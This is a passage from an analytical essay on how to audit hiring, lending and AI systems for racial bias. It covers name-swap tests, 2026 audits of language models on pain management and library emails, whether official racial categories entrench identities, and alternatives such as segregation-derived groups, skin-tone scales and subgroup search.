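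Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments; it arose overall because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. Pearl treats the choice of department as an effect of sex, so a researcher can hold it constant to find the direct effect of sex on admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social status, so a researcher who holds department constant removes part of what the study is about.

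The same problem arises for race if race consists partly of social position. An auditor who changes an applicant's race but keeps the same neighbourhood, school and family wealth has either left part of the applicant's race unchanged or changed what those facts mean. For example, a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, suggests something different about a white applicant than about a Black one.

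Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that counterfactual fairness requires an untenable theory of race. If races do not exist, a counterfactual has no race to change. If races are social, they can't be separated from the unequal society that produced them. The remaining theory is that race is a biological trait, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as outdated.

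This argument against scepticism about race is too quick. Hochman, who thinks racialized groups exist but races do not, could still test how a program responds to signs that someone belongs to a racialized group.

Kasirzadeh and Smart's other objection is harder to answer. They consider the claim that an applicant called Nora would have received a loan if she had not been Latina. Whether this is true depends on what the auditor assumes about a Nora who is not Latina. She might have the income Nora has now, or the income Nora would have had if nobody had ever treated her as Latina. Kasirzadeh and Smart want designers to state what they take race to be and what justifies keeping almost everything else about a person fixed.

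### Changing part of race, or only a signal

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow accept that race has many parts and compare it to a bundle of sticks. As Mossé and colleagues explain, an auditor can't change the whole bundle but can change some of the sticks, such as a name or a neighbourhood. Discrimination occurs if any of these sticks causes worse treatment. Kohler-Hausmann worries that changing one stick could rearrange the others. If researchers sent a city's employers a huge number of applications from people called Jamal, the employers might change their minds about who has that name. A small test is unlikely to have this effect, and a test on software doesn't have it unless the software learns from the test.

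Others say that a name-swap audit measures the effect of a signal of race rather than of race itself. Greiner and Rubin, for example, hold that the researcher changes the decision-maker's perception of an applicant's race. The applicant's life stays the same, so nobody has to imagine what it would have been like with a different race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, ask what perceiving someone's race includes. They cite studies in which Black names led people to form beliefs about an applicant's class and criminal record. If those beliefs are part of perceiving someone as Black, a researcher who holds class and criminal record constant removes part of the effect. If they are separate, changing the name changes several things at once. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not think this makes tests of discrimination impossible, but they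 want researchers to say what they think race is and what fair treatment would require.

Mossé and colleagues offer a way to keep treating race as a cause. They imagine a bird trained to peck at anything red. An experimenter who changes an object from red to blue must also change its exact shade, perhaps from crimson to cyan, but it still makes sense to say the bird pecks because the object is red. They think race can likewise summarise many detailed facts about a person, and that an auditor changes someone's race by changing some of those facts.

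This works for the bird because every change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect. With race, the effect may depend on which detail changes. Suppose replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" lowers the chance of selection by 2 percentage points, and replacing Harvard with Howard lowers it by 12. Neither number is "the effect of race", and the auditor has to decide how to combine them.

The auditor also has to decide which facts should change along with the protected attribute. Mossé and colleagues describe an imaginary study of sex discrimination in which a male and a female actor with similar résumés attend interviews, both wearing make-up and a skirt. Few people would call this a fair comparison, because make-up and a skirt mean something different on a man. Mossé and colleagues conclude that choosing what to vary is partly a moral decision.

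The objection therefore shows that a name swap doesn't measure the whole effect of race, but it is a much weaker argument against using the test at all. If a program consistently scores the same résumé lower under Jamal's name, the name is affecting the score, whatever race turns out to be, and the employer has to explain why.

The objection matters more when a program passes an audit. On the island where employers refused to hire reds, the software learned to reject applicants with harbour addresses. An auditor who changed only the surnames would find no difference, even though the software rejects most reds. Changing the address too would reveal the problem, but the employer could object that the address shows how far an applicant has to travel. The auditor would then need a reason to treat the address as a sign of group membership.

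### The law on racial proxies

In law, a racial proxy is a variable that stands in for race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, finds that American courts have no settled test for identifying one.

In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court considered a Hawaii law that let only descendants of the islands' 1778 inhabitants vote for the trustees of an agency serving Indigenous Hawaiians. The state pointed out that someone with one ancestor in 64 from that population could vote, while a person of entirely Polynesian descent whose ancestors had lived elsewhere could not. The Court still ruled that ancestry was a proxy for race. In 2023 Justice Clarence Thomas took a stricter view of what counts as a proxy, arguing that laws passed after the Civil War to help "freedmen" were race-neutral because not all Black Americans had been enslaved.

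Both variables matched race imperfectly, so the degree of overlap does not explain the different answers. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that judges make a political choice in these cases and present it as an obvious fact. Programmers now make similar choices, often by removing postcodes from a program's data while keeping other variables just as closely correlated with race.

The article also argues that some proxies helped to create the racial categories. In 1923 the Supreme Court ruled that Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, was not white and therefore could not become a citizen. The lower court's question to the Supreme Court had described him by caste, religion, blood and birthplace. If officials used such facts to decide who belonged to a race, a programmer can't remove the proxies and leave race as a separate variable. This argument is close to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's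 point about modularity.

### What a name carries besides race

Changing only a name can also change the age, class, region or religion that a reader infers. Todd was a fashionable name in the United States in the 1960s, so a reader may imagine Todd as older than DeShawn. An Arabic name may suggest that a person is Muslim, so a worse response to it could reflect hostility to a religion, an ethnic group or both.

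An auditor can separate some of these associations by using more names. Suppose people in a pilot study sort names by the race and class they suggest, and a program selects the same résumés at these rates:

| | Name suggests middle class | Name suggests working class |
|---|---|---|
| Name suggests white | 60% | 56% |
| Name suggests Black | 54% | 50% |

An auditor who compared only a middle-class white name with a working-class Black one would report a racial gap of 10 percentage points. The gap between names of the same class is 6 points, and the other 4 come from class. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann might object that an employer who assumes Black applicants are poor is discriminating by race, so the smaller number could understate the problem. Publishing all four rates lets readers judge this.

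These associations also depend on where the reader lives. Jamal is an Arabic name, so an employer in Amman would have no reason to think that an applicant named Jamal was African American. "Jose Hernandez" suggests an ethnic minority in Chicago but not in Mexico City. In Brazil, a surname is a poor signal of race because full siblings usually share one but can be classified differently. A name swap works best where local groups use different names, as they partly do in the United States. An auditor elsewhere should ask local people what they infer from each name before using it.

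### An audit of pain management

Two audits from 2026 applied the method to language models. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked models to assess patients in pain. They chose this task because American doctors give less pain treatment to patients from racial and ethnic minorities, and a model could have learned the same pattern from medical texts.

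Each patient description appeared in eight versions, for men and women who were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, while others conveyed race only through a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid, a strong painkiller. Young and Matthews compared every other version with the one about a white man. They began with four models and six cases, then extended the test to 50 cases written by clinicians and 24 configurations of 17 models. A configuration is a model with particular settings, such as whether it reasons at length before answering.

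None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger study showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Young and Matthews could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in pain ratings in 237 of 238 comparisons on the clinicians' cases. A less strict correction within each configuration left six significant differences, all in favour of Black patients whose race the text stated. The largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points.

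The evidence on opioids is less precise. The first study could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points. In the larger study, 9 of the 238 comparisons on the clinicians' cases could not exclude a 10-point gap in how often the models offered an opioid. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so other patients could hardly have been offered one more often.

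Young and Matthews's design helped them avoid false findings, partly because they measured a noise floor, which is how often a model changes its answer when nothing in the question changes. One small model changed its decision about strong opioids in 16.0% of pairs when they repeated the same question with a different random seed, and in 18.9% when they also changed the name. An auditor who saw only the second figure might think the model was highly sensitive to race, although most of those changes would have occurred anyway.

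They also used at least two names for each group. Another small model, Gemma 3, gave an average pain rating of 7.67 to Greg Baker, 7.77 to Todd Walsh, and between 7.73 and 7.83 to patients with the other 14 names. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the study, the model would have appeared to rate white men's pain lower than everyone else's. The differences are tiny, and Young and Matthews did not test them formally, but they show how one name with an unusual rating could produce an apparent group difference.

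Responses varied much more between models than between patients. Depending on the configuration, the white man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. A hospital therefore can't rely on an audit of a different model, or even of the same model with other settings.

The audit is good evidence that these models did not rate pain lower because of a race term or a familiar name in a short, structured task. It is weaker evidence about how they handle long medical records, where race may appear through many small clues. Young and Matthews chose the Hispanic and Asian names for the first six cases without testing how people read them. Their panel did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

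### An audit of library services

Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, tested three small open models from 2024 by having them answer emails as librarians, on topics such as finding articles or uploading a résumé. Each sender had a name and belonged to one of six groups based on the US census: white, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, Hispanic, and people of two or more races. They collected 2,500 answers from each model for academic libraries and 2,500 for public ones.

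The researchers then trained classifiers to guess the sender's group from the 50 most common content words in the answers. If a model wrote differently to different groups, a classifier should do better than chance, which is 16.7% with six groups. The best one beat chance by 3.1 percentage points, and none of the 18 tests was statistically significant. The method did detect a difference by sex. In the academic setting, one model began with "Dear" and the sender's name in 66.1% of its answers to women and 48.4% of its answers to men.

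Two answers could use the same common words even if one sent the reader to the wrong database, so similar wording does not guarantee equally good help. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call their test a first screen. Earlier studies of human librarians measured the quality of service directly. One found that emails signed with African American or Arab-sounding names received less complete and less courteous replies.

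The null result for race may also have occurred because the names carried too little information. The researchers chose first names by sex alone, so only surnames could signal race. They drew the surnames from census data and assigned each sender to a group based on the racial breakdown of people with that surname. Of Americans called Wang, for example, 95.2% are Asian, 2.6% are white and 0.3% are Black. Senders in different groups can therefore have the same surname. This matters most for surnames that are common among both Black and white Americans, since a model can't treat two senders differently by race if their names are identical.

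Suppose a model would read 90% of the "white" names as white but only 30% of the "Black" names as Black, and assign the rest to the other group. The formula for mismatched labels then gives a multiplier of 0.9 + 0.3 − 1, or 0.2, so a real difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 2. The researchers could have checked for this mismatch by asking each model, or a group of Americans, to guess the race of every sender.

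### Testing a model with the signals it learned

A language model learns its associations from text, much of it written by people who use racial categories. If American writers often connect certain names with poverty or crime, a model may repeat the connection when it reads a résumé. Swapping the names tests for this bias directly. An auditor has to use the same signals the writers used, so it helps that these signals come from folk categories.

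Familiar signals may also be the ones that developers have trained a model to handle carefully. Young and Matthews suggest this may be why the small shift in favour of Black patients was weaker when only a name indicated race, but they did not test the idea. If it is right, a model could pass audits that use race terms and well-known names but still respond badly to less obvious signals.

As Wang and colleagues report, Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that language models, including GPT-4, made positive statements about African Americans when someone named the group. But the models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments.

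A much larger study by Tonneau and colleagues, which Young and Matthews describe, used 14.8 million prompts to compare different cues for the same group. The cues changed the models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped, and the apparent bias varied in size and direction. This variation is a problem for Mossé and colleagues' proposal to treat race as a single cause, at least for these models, because the proposal works only if different ways of changing race have roughly the same effect.

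A model may also have learned several folk taxonomies, since its training text can come from many societies. An audit that swaps American names tests only for associations with American categories, so an audit for caste bias needs names that Indian readers associate with particular castes.

An auditor should test several cues to race separately and report the result for each. Suppose a hiring program treats applicants named Greg and Jamal alike but gives lower scores to cover letters in African American English. A test that swaps only the names would find no difference by name, but this wouldn't show that the program has no racial bias.

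## Whether audits entrench racial categories, and how to audit without them

The worry about reification is that an audit can measure unfairness accurately and still do harm by helping to keep racial categories in place. Applicants who have to pick a race on a form may come to think of themselves in terms of its categories, and readers of the results may come to see the groups as natural.

### How classifying people can change them

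In *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking describes a "looping effect", in which people change in response to a classification and experts then have to change the classification to fit them. One of his examples is multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. Their patients had two or three personalities at first, but within a decade the average was 17. Therapists came to expect large numbers and encouraged patients to produce more.

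Hacking says that in 1955 multiple personality was not "a way to be a person", because nobody understood their own life or dealt with their family and employers in those terms. This is what matters to him, and he thinks the argument over whether multiple personality was real is pointless. He makes the same point about high-functioning autism. People with its traits probably existed in 1950, but they could not think of themselves as high-functioning autistic people until doctors had diagnosed autism in children and some of those children had grown up.

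Race can work similarly. A woman who moves from Salvador to New York and begins to call herself Hispanic keeps the same body and ancestors but gains a new way to describe herself and a new group to belong to.

Hacking lists counting and bureaucracy among the "engines" that make up people. School systems, for example, use fixed criteria to find children who need help, and the criteria then help define what it is to be autistic. A form such as the EEO-1 might similarly help define what it is to be Asian. Hacking also lists resistance, in which people take a classification back from the experts, as the gay pride movement did.

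Looping depends on people knowing how others classify them. *Issues in the Rhetoric of Science* explains that people can learn about a category and change their behaviour, whereas quarks do not react to the word "quark". The risk therefore depends on how the auditor gets the labels. If an auditor guesses race from surnames and tells nobody, applicants have nothing to react to. The same is true of a name-swap test, because its applicants are invented. Looping is more likely when every applicant fills in a form that asks for their race.

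### Evidence that official categories change identities

The best evidence comes from Brazil, where the government began to attach benefits to racial categories that it had long used only for counting. From 2001, universities reserved places for applicants who classified themselves as brown (*parda*) or black (*preta*). Bailey, Fialho and Loveman (2018), in *How States Make Race*, compared national surveys of city-dwellers from 1995 and 2008. Both surveys asked people to describe their colour or race in their own words and then to choose from the census list. This table gives the share of people in each official category who had already used the same word unprompted:

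| Category chosen from the list | 1995 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 73% | 83% |
| Brown (*parda*) | 18% | 45% |
| Black (*preta*) | 29.5% | 27% |

*Parda* had been on official forms for generations without becoming a popular word, so its rise after 2001 suggests that the quotas mattered more than the official counts. The evidence is limited because Bailey and colleagues had only two surveys and no comparison country. Osorio also reports surveys in which the use of official terms varied before the quotas existed.

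People did not always adopt the government's terms. Among people who chose *preta* from the list in 2008, those with an elementary education had an estimated 34% chance of having used that word unprompted, compared with 7% for those with a college education. Bailey and colleagues think the more educated preferred *negra*, the term that Brazil's Black movements had promoted.

Two other studies provide evidence that quotas affect how people identify by race. *Unmixing for Race Making in Brazil* describes an experiment in which mentioning quotas for Black people nearly doubled the share of respondents who chose that category. *Inside the black box* (2015) surveyed students during college and again afterwards, and found that quotas had led to a lasting shift from non-black to black identification. Because the shift outlasted college, it was probably more than a tactic for getting a university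 place, though Brazil's quotas in public employment could also have given graduates a reason to keep identifying as black.

An applicant in New York gains nothing by ticking one box instead of another if the employer uses the answer only for an audit. Such an audit is closer to a census than to a quota. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a census may have little influence on how people see themselves, because most countries hold one only every ten years and the published results do not identify anyone. Bailey and colleagues are also surprised that so few studies have tested whether official categories change identities.

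Forms can affect people without changing their identities. In *Examining identity disclosure*, American adults of mixed ancestry recalled feeling ashamed or dishonest when a form allowed them only one race. One asked "which part of me kind of dies just for this simple classification". People felt recognised when they could choose several races. Some had stopped answering such questions, a form of resistance that also leaves gaps in the auditor's data.

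### Evidence on conflict and attitudes

Official categories might also make people more hostile to other groups. Lieberman and Singh (2012) propose that when institutions compare groups, they signal a line between "us" and "them", which makes people worry more about their group's status and makes it easier for leaders to turn them against others. Their later study in World Politics (2017) examined more than 1,000 census questionnaires from over 150 countries. It found that countries whose censuses counted ethnic, racial or religious groups were more likely to have conflict between such groups, including civil war.

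This association does not establish causation, because a government may start counting groups that are already in conflict. *Communalizing Colonial Policies and Postcolonial Ethnic Warfare* (Lange, Amasyali and Jeong, 2021) found that colonial census categories in the former British Empire had limited or mixed effects on later ethnic wars, but policies that gave some groups more legislative seats or places in the security forces made war more likely. This fits the evidence from Brazil, where people adopted an official category after it began to affect who received something valuable.

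A company's publication of impact ratios is a much smaller act than either government policy, but readers may still draw the wrong lesson from them. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Whites' Support of Prison Reform Depends on Their Perception* (2014) reports an experiment by Rebecca Hetey and Jennifer Eberhardt on New York's "stop and frisk" policing. They told some white Americans that 40% of prison inmates nationwide were Black, and others that 60% of inmates in New York City were. When they asked both groups to sign a petition against the policy, 33% of the first group agreed but only 12% of the second.

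Everyone in that experiment saw a racial statistic, so the experiment did not compare publishing such figures with withholding them. The two statistics also described different places. People can easily read a racial group's share of prisoners as a fact about who commits crimes, whereas an impact ratio describes how applicants fared under a program.

Other experiments had more varied results. Public Health Post's *Communicating Covid-19 Racial Disparities* describes a study in which some Americans learned that the Covid-19 death rate was about 2.5 times as high for Black Americans as for white Americans. The effects were mixed overall, but white people with relatively negative views of Black people then rated their own risk of infection as lower. In an experiment across several countries, *Confronting racism of omission* found that facts about racial inequality changed people's perceptions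 of inequality more than their explanations for it or their views on policy. The effect was strongest among participants from the white majority and appeared across political parties. Racial statistics can therefore correct a false belief that there is little inequality, even without changing how readers explain it.

The wording of a result may matter too. Kim (2025), in *Racial re-inscriptions*, repeats Karen and Barbara Fields's example of the sentence "Black southerners were segregated because of their skin color", which leaves out the people who did the segregating and makes segregation sound like a property of its victims. An audit report that explains a low ratio by "the effect of race" has the same fault. A better report would say that the program selected 45% of the applicants in group B and 60% of those in group A.

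None of these studies tested an audit of an AI system. They give good reason to think that valuable benefits can change which category people choose, and that racial statistics can backfire with some readers. Evidence that counting alone makes racial categories stronger is thin and disputed.

### Benthall and Haynes's dilemma

Benthall and Haynes base their worry about audits on a theory of how racial categories persist. Officials and other people assign a person to a race based on appearance, ancestry and class. Society separates the races into different neighbourhoods, schools and jobs, which give them different opportunities and lead to different outcomes. People take this inequality as evidence that the categories are real, and the cycle repeats with the next generation.

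Because of this cycle, designers who ignore race build systems that reproduce the inequality, but those who use racial labels to correct it help keep the categories in use.

On current evidence, auditing without racial labels looks riskier than auditing with them. The island's software rejected reds even though it had no category for them, and an auditor without labels would have no direct way to find this out. The harm from using labels is less certain because it depends on how much audits influence the way people think about race.

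Kim describes a similar problem in Germany, where official statistics have avoided racial categories because of the Nazi past. Researchers there have often relied on "migration background", which, like the French use of parents' birthplace, misses people whose parents were born in the country. It also includes white migrants from western Europe who may never face racism. Some surveys now ask people to identify their own race. Kim argues on theoretical grounds that this can turn fluid identities into fixed ones, but he does not want researchers to stop counting. He cites the scholar Mai-Anh Boger, who argues that a movement can pursue at most two of three aims at once: making a minority seem normal, empowering it as a group, and dissolving the category that defines it.

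Demographic data can also distract from a larger problem. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* gives the example of programs that help decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Jailing people based on statistical correlations is already a serious departure from legal norms, but most of the debate has been about whether the predictions are biased. Equal error rates would not address the objection that courts should not use such programs at all.

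### Finding groups from patterns of segregation

Benthall and Haynes propose to escape the dilemma by letting an algorithm find segregated groups without using racial labels. The method has five steps:

1. Describe each person by a list of yes-or-no features related to appearance, class and national origin.
2. Add up the features of everyone in each neighbourhood, and adjust the totals so that neighbourhoods are comparable.
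3. Find the first principal component of these totals. This is the weighted combination of features that varies most from one neighbourhood to another.
4. Use the same weights to give each person a score, and divide people into two groups at some threshold.
5. Use these groups in place of races when testing a program for fairness.

The auditor does not have to define race or decide which races exist. If people in one city live apart mainly by religion and people in another by skin colour, the method could find different groups in each, provided the auditor recorded the relevant features. This would avoid applying American categories in Slovakia or Mumbai.

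#### A worked example

Suppose a city has four neighbourhoods with 1,000 people in each, and the auditor records only whether each person has a high income and whether the person has dark skin:

| Neighbourhood | High income | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| North | 90% | 30% |
| East | 70% | 50% |
| South | 30% | 50% |
| West | 10% | 70% |

Income varies much more between neighbourhoods than skin colour does. The first principal component is

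$$\text{score} = 0.92 \times \text{high income} - 0.38 \times \text{dark skin}$$

where each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A person with a high income and light skin scores 0.92, and one with a high income and dark skin scores 0.54. For people with low incomes, the scores are 0 with light skin and −0.38 with dark skin. The average score in the city is 0.27. If the auditor divides people there, everyone with a high income goes into one group and everyone with a low income into the other. The method has found income groups.

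Suppose an employer considers all 4,000 people and selects 60% of those with light skin and 30% of those with dark skin, whatever their income. The impact ratio by skin colour is 0.50. If income and skin colour are unrelated within each neighbourhood, 840 of the 2,000 people with high incomes have dark skin, as do 1,160 of the 2,000 with low incomes. The employer therefore selects 47.4% of the high-income group and 42.6% of the low-income group. The impact ratio by income is 0.90, so the employer passes the audit despite discriminating severely by skin colour.

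An auditor could also examine the second principal component, the main pattern left after accounting for the first. It puts most of its weight on skin colour, and dividing people at its average score would separate them exactly by skin colour. But it accounts for only about 3% of the variation between neighbourhoods, so an auditor who kept only the large components would discard it.

The choice of features can also change the groups. Suppose the auditor describes appearance with three features that always occur together, such as dark skin, dark eyes and tightly curled hair. Appearance then counts three times in the calculation, and the first component divides people by appearance instead of income, even though the city's residents and their jobs are the same as before.

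#### Social ties

Benthall and Haynes suggest that auditors could use social ties instead of neighbourhoods. The auditor adds the features of each pair of connected people, such as two friends, and looks for the combination of features that varies most between pairs. This might suit a city like Mumbai, where rich and poor often live side by side but people usually marry within their caste.

The method works because friends who are alike have more extreme totals. If half the population has a feature and every friendship is between people who match on it, each pair has a total of 0 or 2. If friendships are random, half the pairs have a total of 1. In general, for a feature that a share $p$ of people have, the variance of the total is

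$$2p(1-p)(1+r)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between friends, and everyone has the same number of friends. The formula also points to a weakness. A feature that half the people have gives a variance of 0.50 even if friendships ignore it completely ($r=0$). A feature that 10% of people have gives only 0.36 even if they are friends exclusively with one another ($r=1$). An auditor who followed the method literally could therefore pick a common but harmless feature over one that marks a small, isolated minority. Comparing each feature with what random friendships would produce should fix this.

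#### Untested effects

Benthall and Haynes had not implemented or tested their design. They suggest collecting racial labels for a population and checking how well the principal components match them. This would show whether the groups resembled races, but it would bring back the labels the method was meant to avoid. They write that if the groups did not match the labels, critics could argue that the method fails to address racial inequality. Benthall and Haynes would still welcome a mismatch that uncovered an unrecognised kind of discrimination.

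They add that it would take a long-term study to learn whether such systems weaken racial categories. A fairer program could give people from segregated groups more similar opportunities, but it might do little to change where they live or whom they know.

### Objections to race-like groups

Hanna and colleagues share Benthall and Haynes's concern about racial labels but reject their solution of replacing race with race-like groups. They argue that this avoids the problem of measuring race, which itself has effects because people and institutions sort others into races and act on the result. The worked example supports this objection, because the employer reacted to skin colour and an auditor who sorted people by income missed most of what happened.

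They also object that race works differently in different settings. Where people live may be the right basis for studying housing, but it is less clearly suited to studying courts, schools or jobs. They see some merit in the proposal because it ties the measure to one inequality, residential segregation. An auditor could extend the idea by looking for groups that employers keep apart in the workplace, though this would require another dataset and another choice of features.

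Their last main objection is that people will interpret race-like groups as races. Genetics researchers warn customers not to treat ancestry test results as their race, but many customers do. Benthall and Haynes describe a similar case. Facebook let advertisers target users by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from the pages and posts users engaged with, and insisted that this was not race. Journalists found that advertisers could use the categories to exclude Black, Hispanic and Asian users from housing advertisements. If an auditor published results for "Group 1" and "Group 2" and most people in Group 2 were Black, readers would probably notice and interpret the groups as races.

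This objection weakens the claim that the method avoids reification, but the groups may still be useful for finding discrimination. Researchers could test experimentally whether readers treat "Group 2" as more or less natural than "Black".

Hanna and colleagues also recommend looking for unfairness before sorting anyone by race. They cite a review of 13 U.S. places that used software to predict crime. In nine of them, the software took in data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. A reviewer could find that problem by comparing dates, without calculating an error rate for each race. This kind of check works best when there are records of past misconduct, and it would not reveal a bias that nobody had investigated.

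### Skin-tone scales

Another way to avoid racial labels is to sort people by skin tone. Hanna and colleagues credit Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru with making this common in research on face-analysis software. Buolamwini and Gebru considered racial labels too unstable, so in *Gender Shades* (2018) they used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists designed to sort skin into six types by how it reacts to sunlight. The programs they tested misidentified the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

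Skin tone is a suitable category for auditing software whose only input is a photograph, because such software can respond only to appearance. Auditing by skin tone can also reveal differences in treatment within a race. Benthall and Haynes cite research showing that schools and courts in the United States treat lighter-skinned Black people better than darker-skinned ones, a disparity that an auditor with only the label "Black" could not look for.

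A skin tone scale developed to avoid local racial categories can still carry some local differences in how people see skin, because people have to judge the tones. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann and colleagues (2023) studied the ten-tone Monk scale. They found that annotators could reliably match an expert's ratings, even in difficult lighting, but that ratings varied systematically between regions of the world, apparently because annotators had different ideas of what each tone covered. Schumann and colleagues recommend using annotators from several regions and getting more ratings for each image.

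The auditor also has to decide where to divide the scale. Suppose a program fails on 1% of faces at each of the eight lightest tones and 20% at each of the two darkest, with equal numbers of faces at every tone. The error rate for "dark" faces is 8.6% if the auditor counts the five darkest tones as dark, and 20% if the auditor counts only the two darkest. Publishing the rate for every tone avoids this choice, but the results are less precise because each group is smaller.

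Skin tone is much less useful when people discriminate by something else. It would not separate most Roma from other Slovaks, and it is a weak guide to caste. Hanna and colleagues also warn against extending the approach to facial measurements, because past pseudosciences claimed to read character from people's features. They insist that researchers should not equate appearance with race.

### Searching many subgroups

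An auditor can also let a computer search for the groups that a program treats worst. This addresses a limit of ordinary fairness measures, which, as Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, explain, protect only the "average" member of a group. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues give an example in which a program selects only Black men and white women. With 100 people of each kind, the results are:

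| | Men selected | Women selected | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Overall rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares races and sexes separately can find perfect equality even when results differ among combinations of the two. New York's rules require results for combinations of race and sex, so an audit that follows them would catch this pattern, but not a similar one involving race and age.

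The number of combinations grows quickly, so Kearns and colleagues treat the audit as a learning problem. The auditor specifies the attributes to use and the kinds of rules that may define a group. An algorithm then searches for the group $g$ with the largest violation of

$$P(g) \times \left| P(\hat{Y}=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid g) \right| \le \gamma$$

The left side is the group's share of the population multiplied by the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate. The auditor chooses the limit $\gamma$. In the original hiring example, the overall selection rate was 55.5%. B1 made up 10% of the applicants and had a selection rate of 35%, so the left side is 0.10 × 0.205, or about 0.021. With a limit of 0.02, the search would flag B1.

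Weighting by size reduces false alarms but leaves very small groups with little protection. If the program rejected all ten members of a group that made up 1% of applicants, the value would be 0.01 × 0.555, or about 0.006, and the audit would not flag it. Deaf applicants could easily be a group this small.

Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is computationally hard in the worst case, but developed methods that work in practice. In their tests on four datasets, models trained to be fair on each attribute separately could still be substantially unfair to subgroups. Correcting this usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

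Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies a similar idea to predicted probabilities. A program is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people to whom it gives a 70% chance of success do succeed. It is multicalibrated if this is also roughly true within every large enough group that the chosen rules can describe. Suppose the program gives 100 applicants a 70% chance of doing a job well, and 70 of them do. The program is calibrated for these applicants overall. But if half of them went to rural schools, and 45 of those 50 succeeded compared with 25 of the other 50, then 70% was too low for the rural applicants and too high for the rest.

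Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) found in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that models that were already well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well multicalibrated too, so post-processing did not always help. It was more useful for poorly calibrated models. Like a test for equal opportunity, multicalibration cannot correct a biased record of success, such as unfair ratings by managers.

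Searching many subgroups reduces an auditor's dependence on a short official list, but people still choose the attributes, the rules that define subgroups, the minimum subgroup size and the outcome to measure. On the island, a search that included addresses could find that people near the harbour did badly, but someone who knew the island would have to explain that most of them were reds. If the search includes race as an attribute, as in Kearns and colleagues' example, it still needs racial labels.

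A long search will also find some gaps by chance, as sorting by birth month did, so the auditor should use a new set of applicants to check any group the search finds.

### Keeping labels and recording their origin

The simplest alternative is to keep racial labels but record who assigned each one, when and how, as Benthall and Haynes recommend. Two records for the same applicant might read:

| Label | Who assigned it | When | How |
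|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more races | The applicant | 3 March, before the decision | Choice from the seven categories on the application form |
| Hispanic | A recruiter | 17 March, after an interview | Impression from a video call |

The records do not contradict each other, since the first is self-classification and the second is observed race. An auditor can use the notes to work out which label suits the harm under study and whether that label predates the decision. Hanna and colleagues recommend that researchers collect several measures of race where possible and explain why they chose each one.

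The date when people reported their race matters because some later change their answers. According to *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, 6.1% of people in an analysis of US census data, about 9.8 million, reported a different race in 2010 than in 2000. Only 40% of people who chose several races in the 2000 census did so again in a follow-up survey. An auditor who combined old and new records without dates could mistake these different answers for a change in how a program treats a group.

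Recording the origin of labels does not remove the categories, and a list of individual classifications could harm people if it leaked or a government misused it. Benthall and Haynes accept that someone could always put racial data to racist use, whatever its original purpose. They also give no evidence that recording the origin of labels makes readers less likely to regard race as natural. Such records would still help an auditor notice the wrong kind of label, which can hide a large part of a gap.

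Each approach leaves some decisions to people and can miss some kinds of unfairness:

| Approach | What people still choose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Groups from segregation | Features, neighbourhoods or ties, number of components, threshold | Discrimination that does not follow the main lines of segregation |
| Skin-tone scale | Scale, annotators, where to divide it | Discrimination by name, accent, caste or ancestry |
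| Subgroup search | Attributes, rules, minimum size, outcome | Very small groups, and groups that no recorded attribute describes |
| Labels with recorded origins | Categories, boundaries, which label suits the harm | Groups that are not on the list |

For most audits of hiring or lending, labels with recorded origins are the best starting point. Auditors can use them to measure the treatment of groups known to face discrimination, and they cost little more than the labels auditors already use. The other approaches are better as additions. A search through subgroups could find that one part of B does much worse than the rest, and auditors could use a skin-tone scale to explain why a face-recognition program fails. Benthall and Haynes's method might suggest a group missing from the official list, and an auditor could then ask local people who belongs to it and how others treat its members.
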